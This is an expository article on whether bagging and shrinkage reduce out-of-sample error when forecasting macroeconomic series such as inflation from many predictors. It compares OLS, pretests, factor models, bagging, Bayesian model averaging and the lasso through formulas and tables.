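# Bagging and shrinkage for forecasting with many predictors: do they reduce out-of-sample error in macroeconomic and price series?

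## Forecasting one series from many predictors

Bagging and shrinkage are statistical methods for forecasting a series, such as consumer price inflation, when there are many candidate predictors and little historical data. Shrinkage pulls the estimated coefficients of a regression towards zero. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, repeats a whole forecasting procedure on many resampled versions of the data and averages the forecasts. Both methods add some bias but make the forecast depend less on the particular sample. The case for shrinkage goes back to the statistician Charles Stein in 1955, and Leo Breiman introduced bagging in 1996. Economists began using both for macroeconomic forecasting in the early 2000s, once they had databases of a hundred or more monthly series.

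An economist forecasting US inflation over the next twelve months might find useful predictors in unemployment, wages, oil prices, interest rates, housing starts, or any of the other series in FRED-MD, a public database of over 120 monthly US series. Knox, Stock and Watson (2000), in *Empirical Bayes Forecasts of One Time Series Using Many Predictors*, imagined a forecaster with 200 or more monthly predictors going back to January 1959. Even more can be available for smaller economies. *Forecasting in small open emerging economies* (2025) uses about five hundred monthly predictors for inflation in Thailand. But twenty years of monthly data give only 240 observations, and older data come from an economy that may have worked differently.

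### The forecasting regression

The usual starting point is one linear regression. Write n for the number of predictors, T for the number of observations and h for the horizon, which is how many months ahead the forecast looks. Stock and Watson (2006), in *Forecasting and Now-Casting with Disparate Predictors*, use the form

Y(t+h) = μ + α₁y(t) + … + αₚy(t−p+1) + β₁x₁(t) + … + βₙxₙ(t) + e(t+h)

The x terms are the predictors, the y terms are the target's own recent values, and e is the part of Y that none of them can explain. For inflation, Y is the average annual rate over the next h months minus the current month's annual rate. A forecast of Y = 0 therefore means that inflation is expected to average its current rate over those months.

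Economists call this a direct forecast because the regression links today's predictors to the outcome h months later, with separate coefficients for each horizon. An iterated forecast instead estimates a one-month model and runs it forward h times. For forecasts built on a few summary factors, *Forecasting in small open emerging economies* describes direct forecasts as typically better at short horizons, while iterated forecasts can be better at longer ones.

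### Why least squares on everything fails

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients that fit the past best, and with many predictors some of that fit is noise. To see how much this costs, drop the y terms and suppose that the predictors are uncorrelated with one another and each have variance 1. The forecast then misses for two reasons. One is e, whose variance σ² no method can remove. The other is error in the estimated coefficients. Each OLS coefficient has variance σ²/T, there are n of them, and the errors add up:

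expected squared forecast error ≈ σ² + σ²n/T

The second term, the estimation penalty, is the same however useful the predictors are. With 200 predictors and 500 observations, the case Knox and colleagues had in mind, the penalty is 0.4σ². In *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, Stock and Watson (2004) give the practical case of 100 predictors and 240 months, where the penalty is 0.42σ², and remark that "OLS will work poorly".

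Even this penalty is optimistic, since real predictors are correlated and OLS has to estimate the correlations too. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) gives the penalty in that setting as σ²c/(1−c), where c = n/T and both n and T are large. With 200 observations, the penalty is then 0.33σ² instead of 0.25σ² for 50 predictors, and 3σ² for 150. It grows without limit as n approaches T, a spike that Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) analyse in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. When n exceeds T, OLS no longer has a unique solution.

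Carrasco and Rossi (2016), in *In-sample inference and forecasting in misspecified factor models*, add that some candidate predictors will be irrelevant or nearly so, and that keeping them introduces sampling noise with little benefit. In Stock and Watson's forecasts of nine monthly US series over 1974 to 2003, for example, OLS on all the predictors had on average 2.16 times the mean squared error (MSE) of a simple average of forecasts from many small regressions.

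Stein showed that OLS is "inadmissible" when a regression has three or more coefficients, as it does with many predictors. This means that another estimator has an expected squared error that is never higher and is lower for some true coefficients, though the theorem does not establish which alternative is best.

### One coefficient

The trade-off is easiest to follow for a single predictor whose true coefficient is β = bσ/√T, where b measures the coefficient in units of its own standard error. A predictor with b near 1 is weak because its effect, though real, is about as small as the error in estimating it. Knox and colleagues scale coefficients by 1/√T because, if each coefficient stayed at a fixed size as predictors were added, the regression would end up explaining nearly all of the target's variation, which does not happen with macroeconomic series.

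Now multiply the OLS estimate by a weight w between 0 and 1. In units of σ²/T, the expected cost is

(1−w)²b² + w²

where the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. Full inclusion (w = 1) costs 1. Exclusion (w = 0) costs b². So including the predictor pays only if |b| is greater than 1, even though any b other than zero means that the predictor truly belongs in the model. Minimising over w gives a best weight of b²/(1+b²), and the cost at that weight happens to be the same number.

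| True b | Cost of including | Cost of excluding | Best weight, and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 |

Shrinkage improves most on the better of the two extremes, OLS and dropping the predictor, at b = 1, where it halves the added forecast error. It can improve little on OLS when the predictor is strong, and the best weight on a useless predictor is zero, which is the same as dropping it.

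Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, reach the same formula by averaging the forecasts from a small model and a larger model that contains it. They find that the best weight on the larger model is s/(1+s), where s is the signal-to-noise ratio of the extra predictors. When the two models are equally accurate, the best forecast is the simple average of their forecasts.

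A predictor is worth including if |b| exceeds 1, but the usual t test checks only whether b is zero, so a significant t statistic is not enough to justify including it. Clark and McCracken's later paper, *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* (2009), derives the stricter test. For one extra predictor at the 10% level, the squared t statistic must exceed 5.217 instead of 2.706, which means a t statistic of about 2.28 instead of 1.645.

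### Fifty weak predictors

Small reductions in forecast error per coefficient add up. For example, with n = 50 uncorrelated predictors, T = 200 observations and b = 1 for every predictor, the predictors together account for 0.25σ² of the target's variance, or a fifth of the total.

- OLS on all fifty pays the full penalty of 50/200, so its MSE is about 1.25σ².
- A forecast that ignores all fifty loses their whole contribution, and its MSE is also about 1.25σ².
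- Halving every OLS coefficient costs half as much as either, for an MSE of about 1.125σ².

That is 10% less MSE than either extreme, or about 5% less root mean squared error (RMSE). With the true coefficients, the MSE would be σ², so halving removes half of the MSE that estimation error adds, without requiring us to know which predictors matter.

The gain fades as the sample grows. With the same true coefficients and 800 observations, every b doubles to 2 and the best weight rises to 0.8. The MSE is then 1.0625σ² for OLS and 1.05σ² for the best shrinkage forecast, a difference of about 1%.

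The forecaster doesn't know b and has to estimate the weight from the same short sample. A single predictor gives a poor estimate because its squared t statistic averages b² + 1, so even a worthless predictor looks on average like one with b = 1. Clark and McCracken concede that no consistent estimate of b exists in their setting, so they use the OLS value and test with simulations and data whether it is good enough. With many predictors, the forecaster can average the squared t statistics. In the fifty-predictor example they should average about 2, and subtracting 1 gives a typical b² of 1 and a weight of one half. Knox and colleagues extend this idea to an estimator that uses the data to estimate the whole distribution of coefficients. As n and T grow in proportion, its error approaches that of a forecaster who knew the distribution beforehand.

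### Pretests

A more familiar way to deal with too many predictors is to drop most of them. A pretest keeps a predictor, with its full OLS coefficient, if the absolute value of its t statistic exceeds a threshold c, and drops it otherwise. The conventional 5% test has c = 1.96. Stock and Watson (2012) point out in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* that when predictors are uncorrelated, selection by the Akaike information criterion, a score that trades fit against the number of coefficients, amounts in large samples to a pretest with c = √2.

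The rule uses the t statistic, which is b plus noise about as large as a weak predictor's b. A predictor with b = 1 passes the 1.96 threshold about 17% of the time. In the fifty-predictor example, a pretest would therefore keep eight or nine predictors, largely by chance, and nearly all of them would have estimated coefficients at least twice their true size. The pretest's MSE would be about 1.31σ², worse than keeping or dropping all fifty. Pretests do much better when a few predictors are strong and the rest are useless. Bagging is largely a way to smooth the pretest's jump from weight 0 to weight 1.

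Choosing the right variables and forecasting well are also different aims. In *Variable Selection in Predictive Regressions*, Ng (2013) describes the tension between them as unavoidable, whatever the size of the model.

### Factor models and univariate benchmarks

Macroeconomic series tend to move together, so it may help to summarise them before forecasting. Principal components are uncorrelated weighted sums of the predictors, ordered by how much of the predictors' joint variation they account for. In the 132 monthly US series that Stock and Watson examined in 2006, the first component followed real activity and explained 93% of the variation in industrial production. The second and third followed prices and explained 66% of the variation in consumer price inflation.

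A factor model forecasts from only the first few components, usually along with the target's own lags. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, showed that if a few common forces drive the predictors, these forecasts are as accurate in large samples as forecasts made by observing the forces directly. DFM-5 uses five components, so with 200 observations its estimation penalty is 0.025σ², a tenth of the penalty for using fifty predictors.

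DFM-5 gives a weight of 1 to the first five components and 0 to all the others, whatever their t statistics. This is a strong assumption, because the components are ordered by variation among the predictors, without regard to the target. Carrasco and Rossi find in simulations that other methods can beat the usual factor model by a good margin when many factors matter or when the leading ones are unrelated to the target.

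A univariate benchmark uses no outside predictors. An autoregression forecasts the target from its own recent values; AR(4) uses the last four. A random walk forecast, the simplest benchmark, sets future inflation equal to its current rate. Clark and McCracken took up their work because autoregressions often forecast better than models with more information. In their earlier simulations, the output gap (the difference between actual and potential output) helped determine inflation, but a simple autoregression still often forecast as well as the true model or better.

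### Replaying history

To compare methods, economists usually run a pseudo out-of-sample exercise. They pick a past date, estimate each model on data up to that date, forecast h periods ahead, record the error, then move forward one period and repeat. At date t, the latest available outcome is the one for t, so the last observation in an h-period regression pairs that outcome with predictors from h periods earlier. Any choice that depends on data, such as a pretest threshold or a shrinkage weight, must also use only data up to t. The exercise is "pseudo" because the researcher already knows how history turned out, and often uses revised figures that a forecaster at the time did not have.

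The estimation sample can grow with each forecast (an expanding window, also called recursive forecasting) or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest observation as each new one is added (a rolling window). A rolling window adapts faster when the economy changes, but it keeps T small and n/T large. Stock and Watson (2012) used rolling windows of 100 quarters and fifty principal components to forecast 1985 to 2008. They note that such short windows may understate how well shrinkage performs, since the shrinkage weights have to come from the same 100 quarters.

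Researchers then divide a method's MSE or RMSE by a benchmark's. A ratio below 1 means the method did better. Relative MSE is the square of relative RMSE, so for small differences the percentage gain in MSE is about double that in RMSE. In the 2012 comparison, OLS on all fifty components had a median relative RMSE of 1.110 against DFM-5 one quarter ahead, which is 11% worse in RMSE and 23% worse in MSE.

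Some papers report an out-of-sample R² instead, which is 1 minus the relative MSE. *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (2026) reports 38.71% for average US inflation two quarters ahead, against a forecast that inflation stays at its current rate. This corresponds to a relative MSE of 0.61 and a relative RMSE of 0.78. Part of this large gain probably comes from a weak benchmark, since a single quarter's inflation is noisy and the benchmark includes that noise in its forecast.

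A test of equal accuracy checks whether the gap in accuracy between two methods is larger than chance would explain. The common Diebold–Mariano test takes the difference between the two methods' squared errors at each date and checks whether the average difference is far from zero, given how much the differences vary. The evaluation period may be too short to detect a real difference, so failing to reject equal accuracy does not show that the methods are equally good. A model confidence set extends the idea to many methods. The procedure repeatedly removes the worst performer until it can no longer reject equal accuracy among the rest. The remaining methods include the best one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and if the data are uninformative, almost every method remains.

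### Four rivals

A claim that bagging or shrinkage reduces forecast error can therefore be relative to any of four alternatives: OLS on all predictors, a pretest, a small factor model, or a univariate benchmark. The earlier example shows how much the choice matters, if we now assume that the fifty predictors are principal components and that the target's own past is uninformative. The table gives expected MSE in units of σ². In the first column, every component has b = 1. In the second, the total signal is the same, but only the first five components carry it.

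| Forecast | Signal spread over all fifty | Signal in the first five |
|---|---|---|
| OLS on all fifty | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Pretest, c = 1.96 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| Factor model, five components | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| Univariate benchmark | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Every OLS coefficient halved | 1.125 | 1.125 |

The halved forecast has the same expected error in both columns and beats OLS and the univariate benchmark by 10% in each. It beats the factor model by 10% in the first column but does about 10% worse in the second, where the pretest also does slightly better than the halved forecast. Real series may not match either column, and a univariate benchmark is harder to beat when the target's own past values help predict it, as they often do for inflation.

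## Theory: what bagging does to a selection rule

A pretest at the 5% level drops a predictor with a t statistic of 1.95 and keeps one with a t statistic of 1.97 at full weight. A few unusual months in the sample can therefore change the forecast a lot. Bagging replaces this jump with a weight that rises smoothly with the size of the t statistic. Whether this lowers the forecast error depends on how strong the predictors are.

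### Breiman's condition

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) begins with an idealised case in which a forecaster has many independent samples from the same population, applies the same procedure to each, and averages the forecasts. The average has a lower expected squared error than a typical single forecast. The reduction equals the variance of the forecasts across samples, so averaging barely helps a procedure whose forecasts hardly vary.

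A forecaster has only one sample, so bagging simulates others with the bootstrap, which draws T observations at random, with replacement, from the T available. Because the simulated samples come from the original sample rather than the population, they introduce some error. Averaging the forecasts across them should reduce error by more than this if the procedure is unstable, meaning that small changes in the data can cause large changes in the forecast. If the procedure is stable, the bagged forecast can be slightly worse than the original.

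Breiman's *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (1996) describes subset selection as unstable because changing a single observation can change which subset of predictors fits best. The same change barely affects ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and drops none. Instability also makes it hard to choose the size of the subset. In Breiman's earlier simulations, the best subset model was often better than the best ridge regression, but subset selection forecast worse because the forecaster could not identify that model.

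Breiman tested bagging on this problem with 30 candidate variables and 60 observations. The variables were correlated, and together they explained about 75% of the variation in the target. He used forward selection, which adds variables one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. He bagged it with 50 resamples and repeated the exercise on 250 simulated data sets for each of three designs:

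- With 3 non-zero coefficients, all fairly large, the best bagged forecast was no better than the best unbagged one.
- With 15 non-zero coefficients, bagging gave a substantial improvement.
- With 27 non-zero coefficients, all relatively small, the improvement was again substantial.

These comparisons use the best number of variables for each method, which a forecaster would have to estimate. In all three designs, bagging made the forecast worse once the regression included enough variables. Breiman's explanation is that a regression on all 30 variables involves no selection and is fairly stable, so averaging has little instability to remove.

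Breiman's largest gains in regression problems came from bagging decision trees, which split the data at estimated cut-off points. Bagging reduced their MSE by 21% to 46% on five data sets, and random forests later built on the same idea.

### The steps for a time series

Breiman's bootstrap draws observations independently, which would scramble the order of monthly data. Kilian and Inoue (2004), in *Bagging Time Series Models*, extended bagging to regressions with many weak predictors and with errors that may be correlated over time or change in volatility. To forecast h months ahead, the steps are:

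1. Arrange the data in rows. Each row pairs an outcome Y(t+h) with the predictors and lags that were known at t. Include only outcomes known by the forecast date.
2. Draw blocks of m consecutive rows at random, with replacement, and join them until the new data set has as many rows as the original.
3. Run the regression on the new data and compute a t statistic for each predictor.
4. Keep the predictors whose t statistics exceed c in absolute value, drop the rest, and re-estimate the regression.
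5. Forecast by putting today's actual predictor values into this regression.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 B times and average the B forecasts.

Drawing whole rows keeps each outcome with its own predictors, and drawing them in blocks keeps most of the dependence between neighbouring months. The predictor values in step 5 are the same for every resample, so only the coefficients differ. Since the regression is linear, averaging the forecasts gives the same result as forecasting once with the averaged coefficients.

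When h is 12, the outcomes for successive months share eleven months of inflation, so the regression errors are correlated even if the model is right, and t statistics based on ordinary standard errors can be badly wrong. Lukas and Hillebrand (2014), in *Bagging Weak Predictors*, use Newey–West standard errors, which allow for this correlation, whenever h is greater than 1.

The block length m must be long enough to keep most of the dependence between months, but short enough to leave many distinct blocks to draw from, so that the resamples don't look too much alike. The errors of an h-month forecast can be correlated over h−1 months, which is a reason not to make blocks much shorter than h. Berkowitz and Kilian (1996), in *Recent Developments in Bootstrapping Time Series*, find that block length affects whether the block bootstrap succeeds, and they propose a way to choose it from the data.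 Lukas and Hillebrand also choose the length automatically, with a rule that Politis and White published in 2004 and later corrected with Patton.

The number of resamples B matters less. In *Bagging, Boosting and Ensemble Methods*, Bühlmann gives 50 or 100 as common choices and notes that B affects only how accurately the average is computed. In one of Breiman's classification problems, a single tree misclassified 29.1% of cases. Bagging reduced this to 21.8% with 10 resamples, 19.4% with 25, and 19.3% with 50 or 100. Regressions with many predictors may need more, because the large-sample theory in Stock and Watson requires B to grow faster than the number of predictors. Lukas and Hillebrand used 299 resamples in their simulations with a single predictor.

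The threshold c is different, because it changes what the procedure does however many resamples there are. The formula for one coefficient shows how.

### The weight on one coefficient

Take a single predictor whose OLS coefficient has t statistic t. In large samples, the bootstrap estimates vary around the original estimate about as much as the original estimate varies around the true coefficient. The t statistic in a resample is therefore approximately

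t* = t + Z

where Z is a standard normal variable. The pretest keeps t* if it is above c or below −c, and replaces it with zero otherwise. Write φ for the standard normal density and Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The two tails contribute the following amounts to the average:

- from resamples with t* > c: tΦ(t−c) + φ(t−c)
- from resamples with t* < −c: t[1 − Φ(t+c)] − φ(t+c)

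The φ terms appear because only resamples with large estimates pass the test. Adding the two contributions and dividing by t gives the weight that bagging puts on the OLS coefficient:

ψ(t) = 1 − Φ(t+c) + Φ(t−c) + [φ(t−c) − φ(t+c)]/t

Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, derived this result. The first three terms add up to the share of resamples that keep the predictor. The last term corrects for the size of the estimates in those resamples. For c = 1.96:

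| t | Resamples that keep the predictor | Average t* when kept | Bagging weight | Pretest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2 | 52% | 2.77 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 3 | 85% | 3.27 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.05 | 0.99 | 1 |

At t = 1, for example, 17% of resamples keep the predictor, with an average t* of 2.45, and the other 83% contribute zero. The average across all resamples is about 0.42. Dividing this by the original t of 1 gives a weight of about 0.42.

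Bagging never drops a predictor. As t approaches zero, the bagging weight approaches 0.28, although the coefficient it multiplies goes to zero. The pretest weight jumps from 0 to 1 between t = 1.9 and t = 2, while the bagging weight rises only from 0.69 to 0.72.

A higher threshold c means more shrinkage. At t = 1, the weight is 0.69 for c = √2 (the Akaike criterion), 0.42 for c = 1.96 (the 5% test), and 0.17 for c = 2.58 (the 1% test). At c = 0 every predictor passes every time and the weight is 1, which is OLS. A forecaster who tunes c must use only past data.

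The bagging weights of 0.42, 0.72 and 0.93 look close to the ideal weights of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, which are calculated from true b values of 1, 2 and 3. Because the bagging weights are calculated from the estimate t instead, the expected error for a given b is an average over all the t statistics that b can produce.

### When bagging beats the pretest, and when it beats OLS

The next table does this for c = 1.96. Costs are again in units of σ²/T.

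| True b | Drop | OLS | Pretest | Bagged pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.26 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.44 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.95 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.27 |

Bühlmann and Yu plot the same comparison of pretest and bagged pretest, and describe the gain as substantial for b between 1 and 3.

The pretest does worst near its threshold. With b = 2, it keeps the predictor in about half of all samples, and the estimate is either zero or at least 1.96 in absolute value. Its variance is 2.11, more than twice that of OLS without selection. Bagging reduces the variance to 1.20, because samples just above and just below the threshold now give almost the same estimate. It also reduces the squared bias from 0.32 to 0.18. Bühlmann and Yu find that bagging lowers the bias for most values of b in this setting, though the effect on variance matters much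 more.

They isolate the effect on variance in a simpler problem, a yes-or-no decision based on whether a sample mean is below a cut-off. If the true mean is exactly at the cut-off, the decision is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its variance is 1/4. The bagged decision is the share of resamples whose mean is below the cut-off. In large samples this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, a third as large. The unbagged decision remains unstable as the sample grows if the true mean stays the same number of standard errors from the cut-off. The same is true of a weak predictor: if b stays at 1 as T grows, the pretest still keeps the predictor in about 17% of samples.

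At b = 0 the pretest is usually right, since it sets the useless coefficient to zero in 95% of samples. In those samples, bagging keeps between 28% and 70% of the estimated coefficient, all of which is noise. At b = 4 the pretest is nearly always right, because it keeps the predictor in 98% of samples. Bagging still shrinks the coefficient when the estimate is low, for instance by 7% at t = 3. This adds a little error, and the pretest has hardly any instability for bagging to offset it by removing.

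Bagging can be much more accurate than the pretest and still less accurate than OLS. At b = 2, it removes over 40% of the pretest's error, but its own error of 1.38 is still well above the OLS error of 1. Among the strengths in the table, bagging has a lower error than both OLS and exclusion only at b = 1.

In the earlier example with the signal spread over all fifty predictors, these values give bagging an MSE of about 1.19σ². This is lower than the MSE of the pretest (1.31σ²) and OLS (1.25σ²), but higher than that of halving every coefficient (1.125σ²). With the signal in the first five components, bagging's MSE is about 1.12σ², close to the pretest's but worse than the factor model's 1.03σ². So bagging improves on a 5% pretest when there are many weak predictors, but a factor model does better if it happens to pick the right components.

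Lukas and Hillebrand question setting a coefficient to zero when it fails the pretest. If theory predicts that unemployment lowers inflation, a small estimate may mean that the effect is weak rather than absent. Their rule uses Clark and McCracken's test of predictive ability, and when a predictor fails, its coefficient is set to one standard error in the expected direction. They then bag this rule. In large samples, the bagged rule has a lower error than ordinary bagging for b between about 0.5 and 3, but a higher error for b below 0.5. It also requires knowing the sign of each effect, which is hard to justify for a hundred correlated predictors.

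### Procedures that are already smooth

Bagging a sample mean returns the same mean, apart from noise from the finite number of resamples. Bühlmann and Yu state this result for linear predictors in general. OLS behaves in nearly the same way, because its bootstrap coefficients centre approximately on the original ones, and averaging them gives roughly the original forecast. Bagging therefore does almost nothing to reduce the variance of the coefficients, which is the main weakness of OLS with many predictors. Bagging reduces forecast error by smoothing a selection step, which OLS on all predictors lacks.

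A rule can also be non-linear without being unstable enough to benefit from bagging. Bühlmann and Yu find that bagging only marginally reduces the variance of the basic component of MARS, a method that fits lines with estimated bends. The fitted line changes slope at a bend but does not jump. In Bühlmann's later tests on full MARS models with finite samples, bagging performed less well and sometimes made the forecasts much worse.

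Buja and Stuetzle show in *Observations on Bagging* that bagging can either raise or lower the MSE of U-statistics, a broad class of smooth estimates built from averages over single observations, pairs, triples and so on. The effect is small in large samples, because bagging changes the MSE only by an amount of order 1/N², where N is the sample size, while the MSE itself is usually of order 1/N. Bagging raises the squared bias of every such estimate that is not linear, and it often lowers the variance but sometimes raises it. The MSE therefore falls only when the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

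Their examples include two familiar statistics:

- The squared sample mean, as an estimate of the squared population mean, is too high on average by the variance of the data divided by N. Bagging adds about the same amount again. No choice of resample size improves the MSE.
- Bagging the sample variance (with divisor N) multiplies it by 1 − 1/N. Some choice of resample size improves the MSE if the data's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is above 2. Normal data have a kurtosis of 3, so here bagging helps slightly.

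The first example shows why bias tends to rise. The usual bootstrap estimate of bias is the average bootstrap estimate minus the original estimate. Bias correction subtracts this difference from the original estimate, but bagging adds it, as Bühlmann points out. Bagging therefore reduces mean squared error only if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises, which is likely for a pretest near its threshold but unlikely for the squared mean.

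Buja and Stuetzle's theory covers smooth estimates, so it is consistent with the large gains for pretests and trees. But it shows that bagging does not reduce the error of every forecasting method. Buja and Stuetzle also found that drawing half of the observations without replacement gives almost the same result as the ordinary bootstrap. Bühlmann estimates that this typically saves more than half of the computing time.

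### Bagging without resampling

A forecaster can also use the formula for ψ(t) to bag a pretest without drawing any resamples. The forecaster runs one regression, computes a t statistic for each predictor, multiplies each OLS coefficient by ψ(t), and forecasts. For h greater than 1, Stock and Watson use t statistics that allow for serial correlation and changing volatility in the errors. Many other shrinkage methods also multiply each OLS coefficient by a weight that depends only on t, so they are easy to compare with bagging.

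Lukas and Hillebrand compared bagging by resampling with bagging by formula in simulations with one predictor and a one-sided test. With only 25 observations, b = 1 and a one-month horizon, the pretest forecast had an MSE of 22.89, after subtracting the unavoidable error and multiplying by 100. Resampling lowered this to 18.13 and the formula to 18.00. The two versions also differed little in forecasts of US inflation.

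The formula applies to many predictors only if they are uncorrelated, as principal components are. Stock and Watson show that it then holds in large samples even when the number of components grows in proportion to the sample size T, as long as it stays below T. The original series are correlated, so each one's t statistic depends on which others are in the regression. If industrial production and employment carry much of the same information, for example, either may pass the test when the other is left out. A forecaster has to resample the data to average over such choices.

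Resampling limits how many predictors the regression can start with. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original observations and repeats others. With 200 observations, it contains only about 126 different ones, so OLS on 150 predictors has no unique solution, even though it has one in the full sample. Kilian and Inoue therefore recommend bagging as an alternative to factor models when the number of predictors is large but much smaller than the number of observations.

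## Theory: shrinkage methods as rules for weighting predictors

The bagging weight ψ(t) is one curve among many. Stock and Watson show that pretests, Bayesian methods and bagging all produce forecasts of the same form when the predictors are uncorrelated and scaled to variance 1:

forecast = Σ ψ(κtᵢ) × δ̂ᵢ × Pᵢ + remainder

Here δ̂ᵢ is the OLS coefficient on predictor i, tᵢ is its t statistic and Pᵢ is the predictor's current value. The remainder goes to zero as the sample grows. The predictors are usually principal components. The constant and the target's own lags enter separately, without shrinkage.

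The number κ is 1 for pretests and bagging. For Bayesian methods, it corrects for a slightly different estimate of the error variance. In their 2004 working paper, Stock and Watson give it as 1/√(1 − n/T), which is 1.15 for 50 components and 200 observations, so a t statistic of 2 counts as 2.31.

### The curves

The pretest has the simplest curve, with ψ(t) = 1 if |t| exceeds c and 0 otherwise.

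A Bayesian forecaster starts from a prior distribution for the scaled coefficients b and uses the posterior mean, which is the average value of b given its estimate. What Stock and Watson call normal Bayes methods also assume independent, normally distributed errors. Write m(u) for the density of t statistics that the prior implies, with u = κt. The weight is

ψ(u) = 1 + ℓ(u)/u, where ℓ(u) = d ln m(u)/du

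The slope ℓ(u) is negative where the density falls as u rises, so it pulls a large positive estimate back towards more common values. If the prior is symmetric around zero with a single peak, the weight lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose b is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/g, so a larger prior precision g means smaller coefficients. The t statistics are then normal with variance 1 + 1/g, the slope is −ug/(1+g), and the weight is 1/(1+g) for every predictor. With g = 1, this rule halves every OLS coefficient.

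Bayesian model averaging (BMA) allows some predictors to be useless. Each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − p and comes from the normal distribution above with probability p. In principle the forecaster then averages over every possible subset of predictors. Stock and Watson calculate that for 130 predictors this would take about 4 × 10²⁸ years at a thousand models per second. With uncorrelated predictors, a formula replaces the search:

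ψ(u) = [1/(1+g)] × paφ(au) / [paφ(au) + (1−p)φ(u)], where a = √(g/(1+g))

The first factor is the shrinkage that applies if the predictor belongs in the model, and the second is the posterior probability that it does. A small p keeps the weight low unless the t statistic is large. A small g leaves strong predictors almost unshrunk.

The lasso also fits this scheme when the predictors are uncorrelated. It moves every estimate towards zero by the same amount and sets to zero any estimate that would otherwise change sign, which is called soft thresholding. The weight is ψ(t) = 1 − c/|t| when |t| exceeds c, and 0 otherwise, where c is the amount of shrinkage in units of the t statistic.

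| t | Pretest, c = 1.96 | Bagging, c = 1.96 | Normal prior, g = 1 | BMA, p = 0.2, g = 1/9 | Lasso, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The table sets κ to 1. Like BMA, bagging gives more weight to predictors with larger t statistics, but it gives weak ones much more weight than BMA does. At t = 2, the probability that the predictor belongs in the model is only 32% under this version of BMA. For large t statistics, bagging approaches full weight, while BMA levels off at 0.90. The lasso approaches full weight slowly because it subtracts the same amount from a t statistic of 10 as from one of 2.

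Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data. In their working paper, Stock and Watson fit p, g and the error variance to the OLS coefficients by maximum likelihood. The curve keeps the S shape of BMA, but the data determine where it rises and how high. In the 2012 article they choose p and g by cross-validation, so the method they label BMA is a form of empirical Bayes. A more flexible version estimates the density m directly from the t statistics and assumes no shape for the prior. This requires estimating the density's slope from perhaps fifty or a hundred points, and Stock and Watson dropped it because the results were unstable.

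### Why the formula survives when the assumptions fail

Macroeconomic data violate the assumptions behind normal Bayes methods. The errors may not be normally distributed, and the predictors respond to the target's past. For instance, if a central bank raises interest rates after a burst of inflation, the interest rate is related to earlier forecast errors for inflation.

The shrinkage formula still holds because it follows from the calculation. A Bayesian program takes the OLS coefficients and an error variance as inputs. If the variance were known, the program would return exactly ψ times each OLS coefficient, whatever process had generated the data. Because the variance is unknown, the program averages over plausible values, which produces the remainder. This remainder vanishes as the data narrow down the variance. A pretest has no remainder. In bagging, the remainder comes from using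 a finite number of resamples and re-estimating the variance in each one. Stock and Watson prove the bagging result for a version that draws artificial errors from a normal distribution instead of resampling the data.

Their large-sample theorems allow n to grow in proportion to T for both Bayesian methods and bagging. The theorems require limits on extreme values, such as a finite twelfth moment of the t statistics for bagging, but they do not require normal errors or predictors that are unaffected by the target's past.

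The theorems describe the forecast each method produces but do not guarantee its accuracy. When the errors are correlated, as they are at a twelve-month horizon, the usual argument that BMA gives the best forecast under its own prior no longer holds. Stock and Watson suggest treating BMA in that case simply as a way of generating sensible shrinkage, and judging it by its results.

### Why no curve wins on every series

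A rule adds forecast error equal to σ²n/T times its average loss across the predictors, where the loss for each predictor depends on its true b. Given the sampling distribution of the estimates, the ranking of methods depends only on ψ and the distribution of the true coefficients.

Abadie and Kasy (2017), in *The Risk of Machine Learning*, give this result a geometric form. They study rules that treat each estimate separately, and show that the expected squared error of any such rule is the sum of two parts. One is a constant that no rule can reduce. The other is the average squared distance between the rule and the best rule. For normally distributed estimates with variance 1, the best estimate of a coefficient with t statistic t is

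Σ bᵢφ(t − bᵢ) / Σ φ(t − bᵢ)

This is an average of all the true coefficients, with more weight on those likely to have produced the observed t. It is also the Bayes rule for a forecaster whose prior is the actual distribution of the coefficients. A forecaster cannot compute it without knowing the true coefficients, but a good curve has to approximate it.

The next table gives the expected squared error per coefficient, in units of σ²/T, for three sets of coefficients. The common weight, the lasso and the pretest each use the best setting for each row, while bagging keeps c = 1.96. The OLS error is 1 in every row.

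| True b | One common weight | Lasso | Pretest | Bagging | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All +1 or −1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 90% zero, 10% +3 or −3 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 90% zero, 10% +4 or −4 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

Among the practical rules, the common weight does best when every predictor is weak. The lasso does best when a few predictors are moderately strong but hard to tell from the useless ones, and the pretest does best when the strong predictors are easy to tell apart. Bagging does not come first in any row, though a better threshold would improve it.

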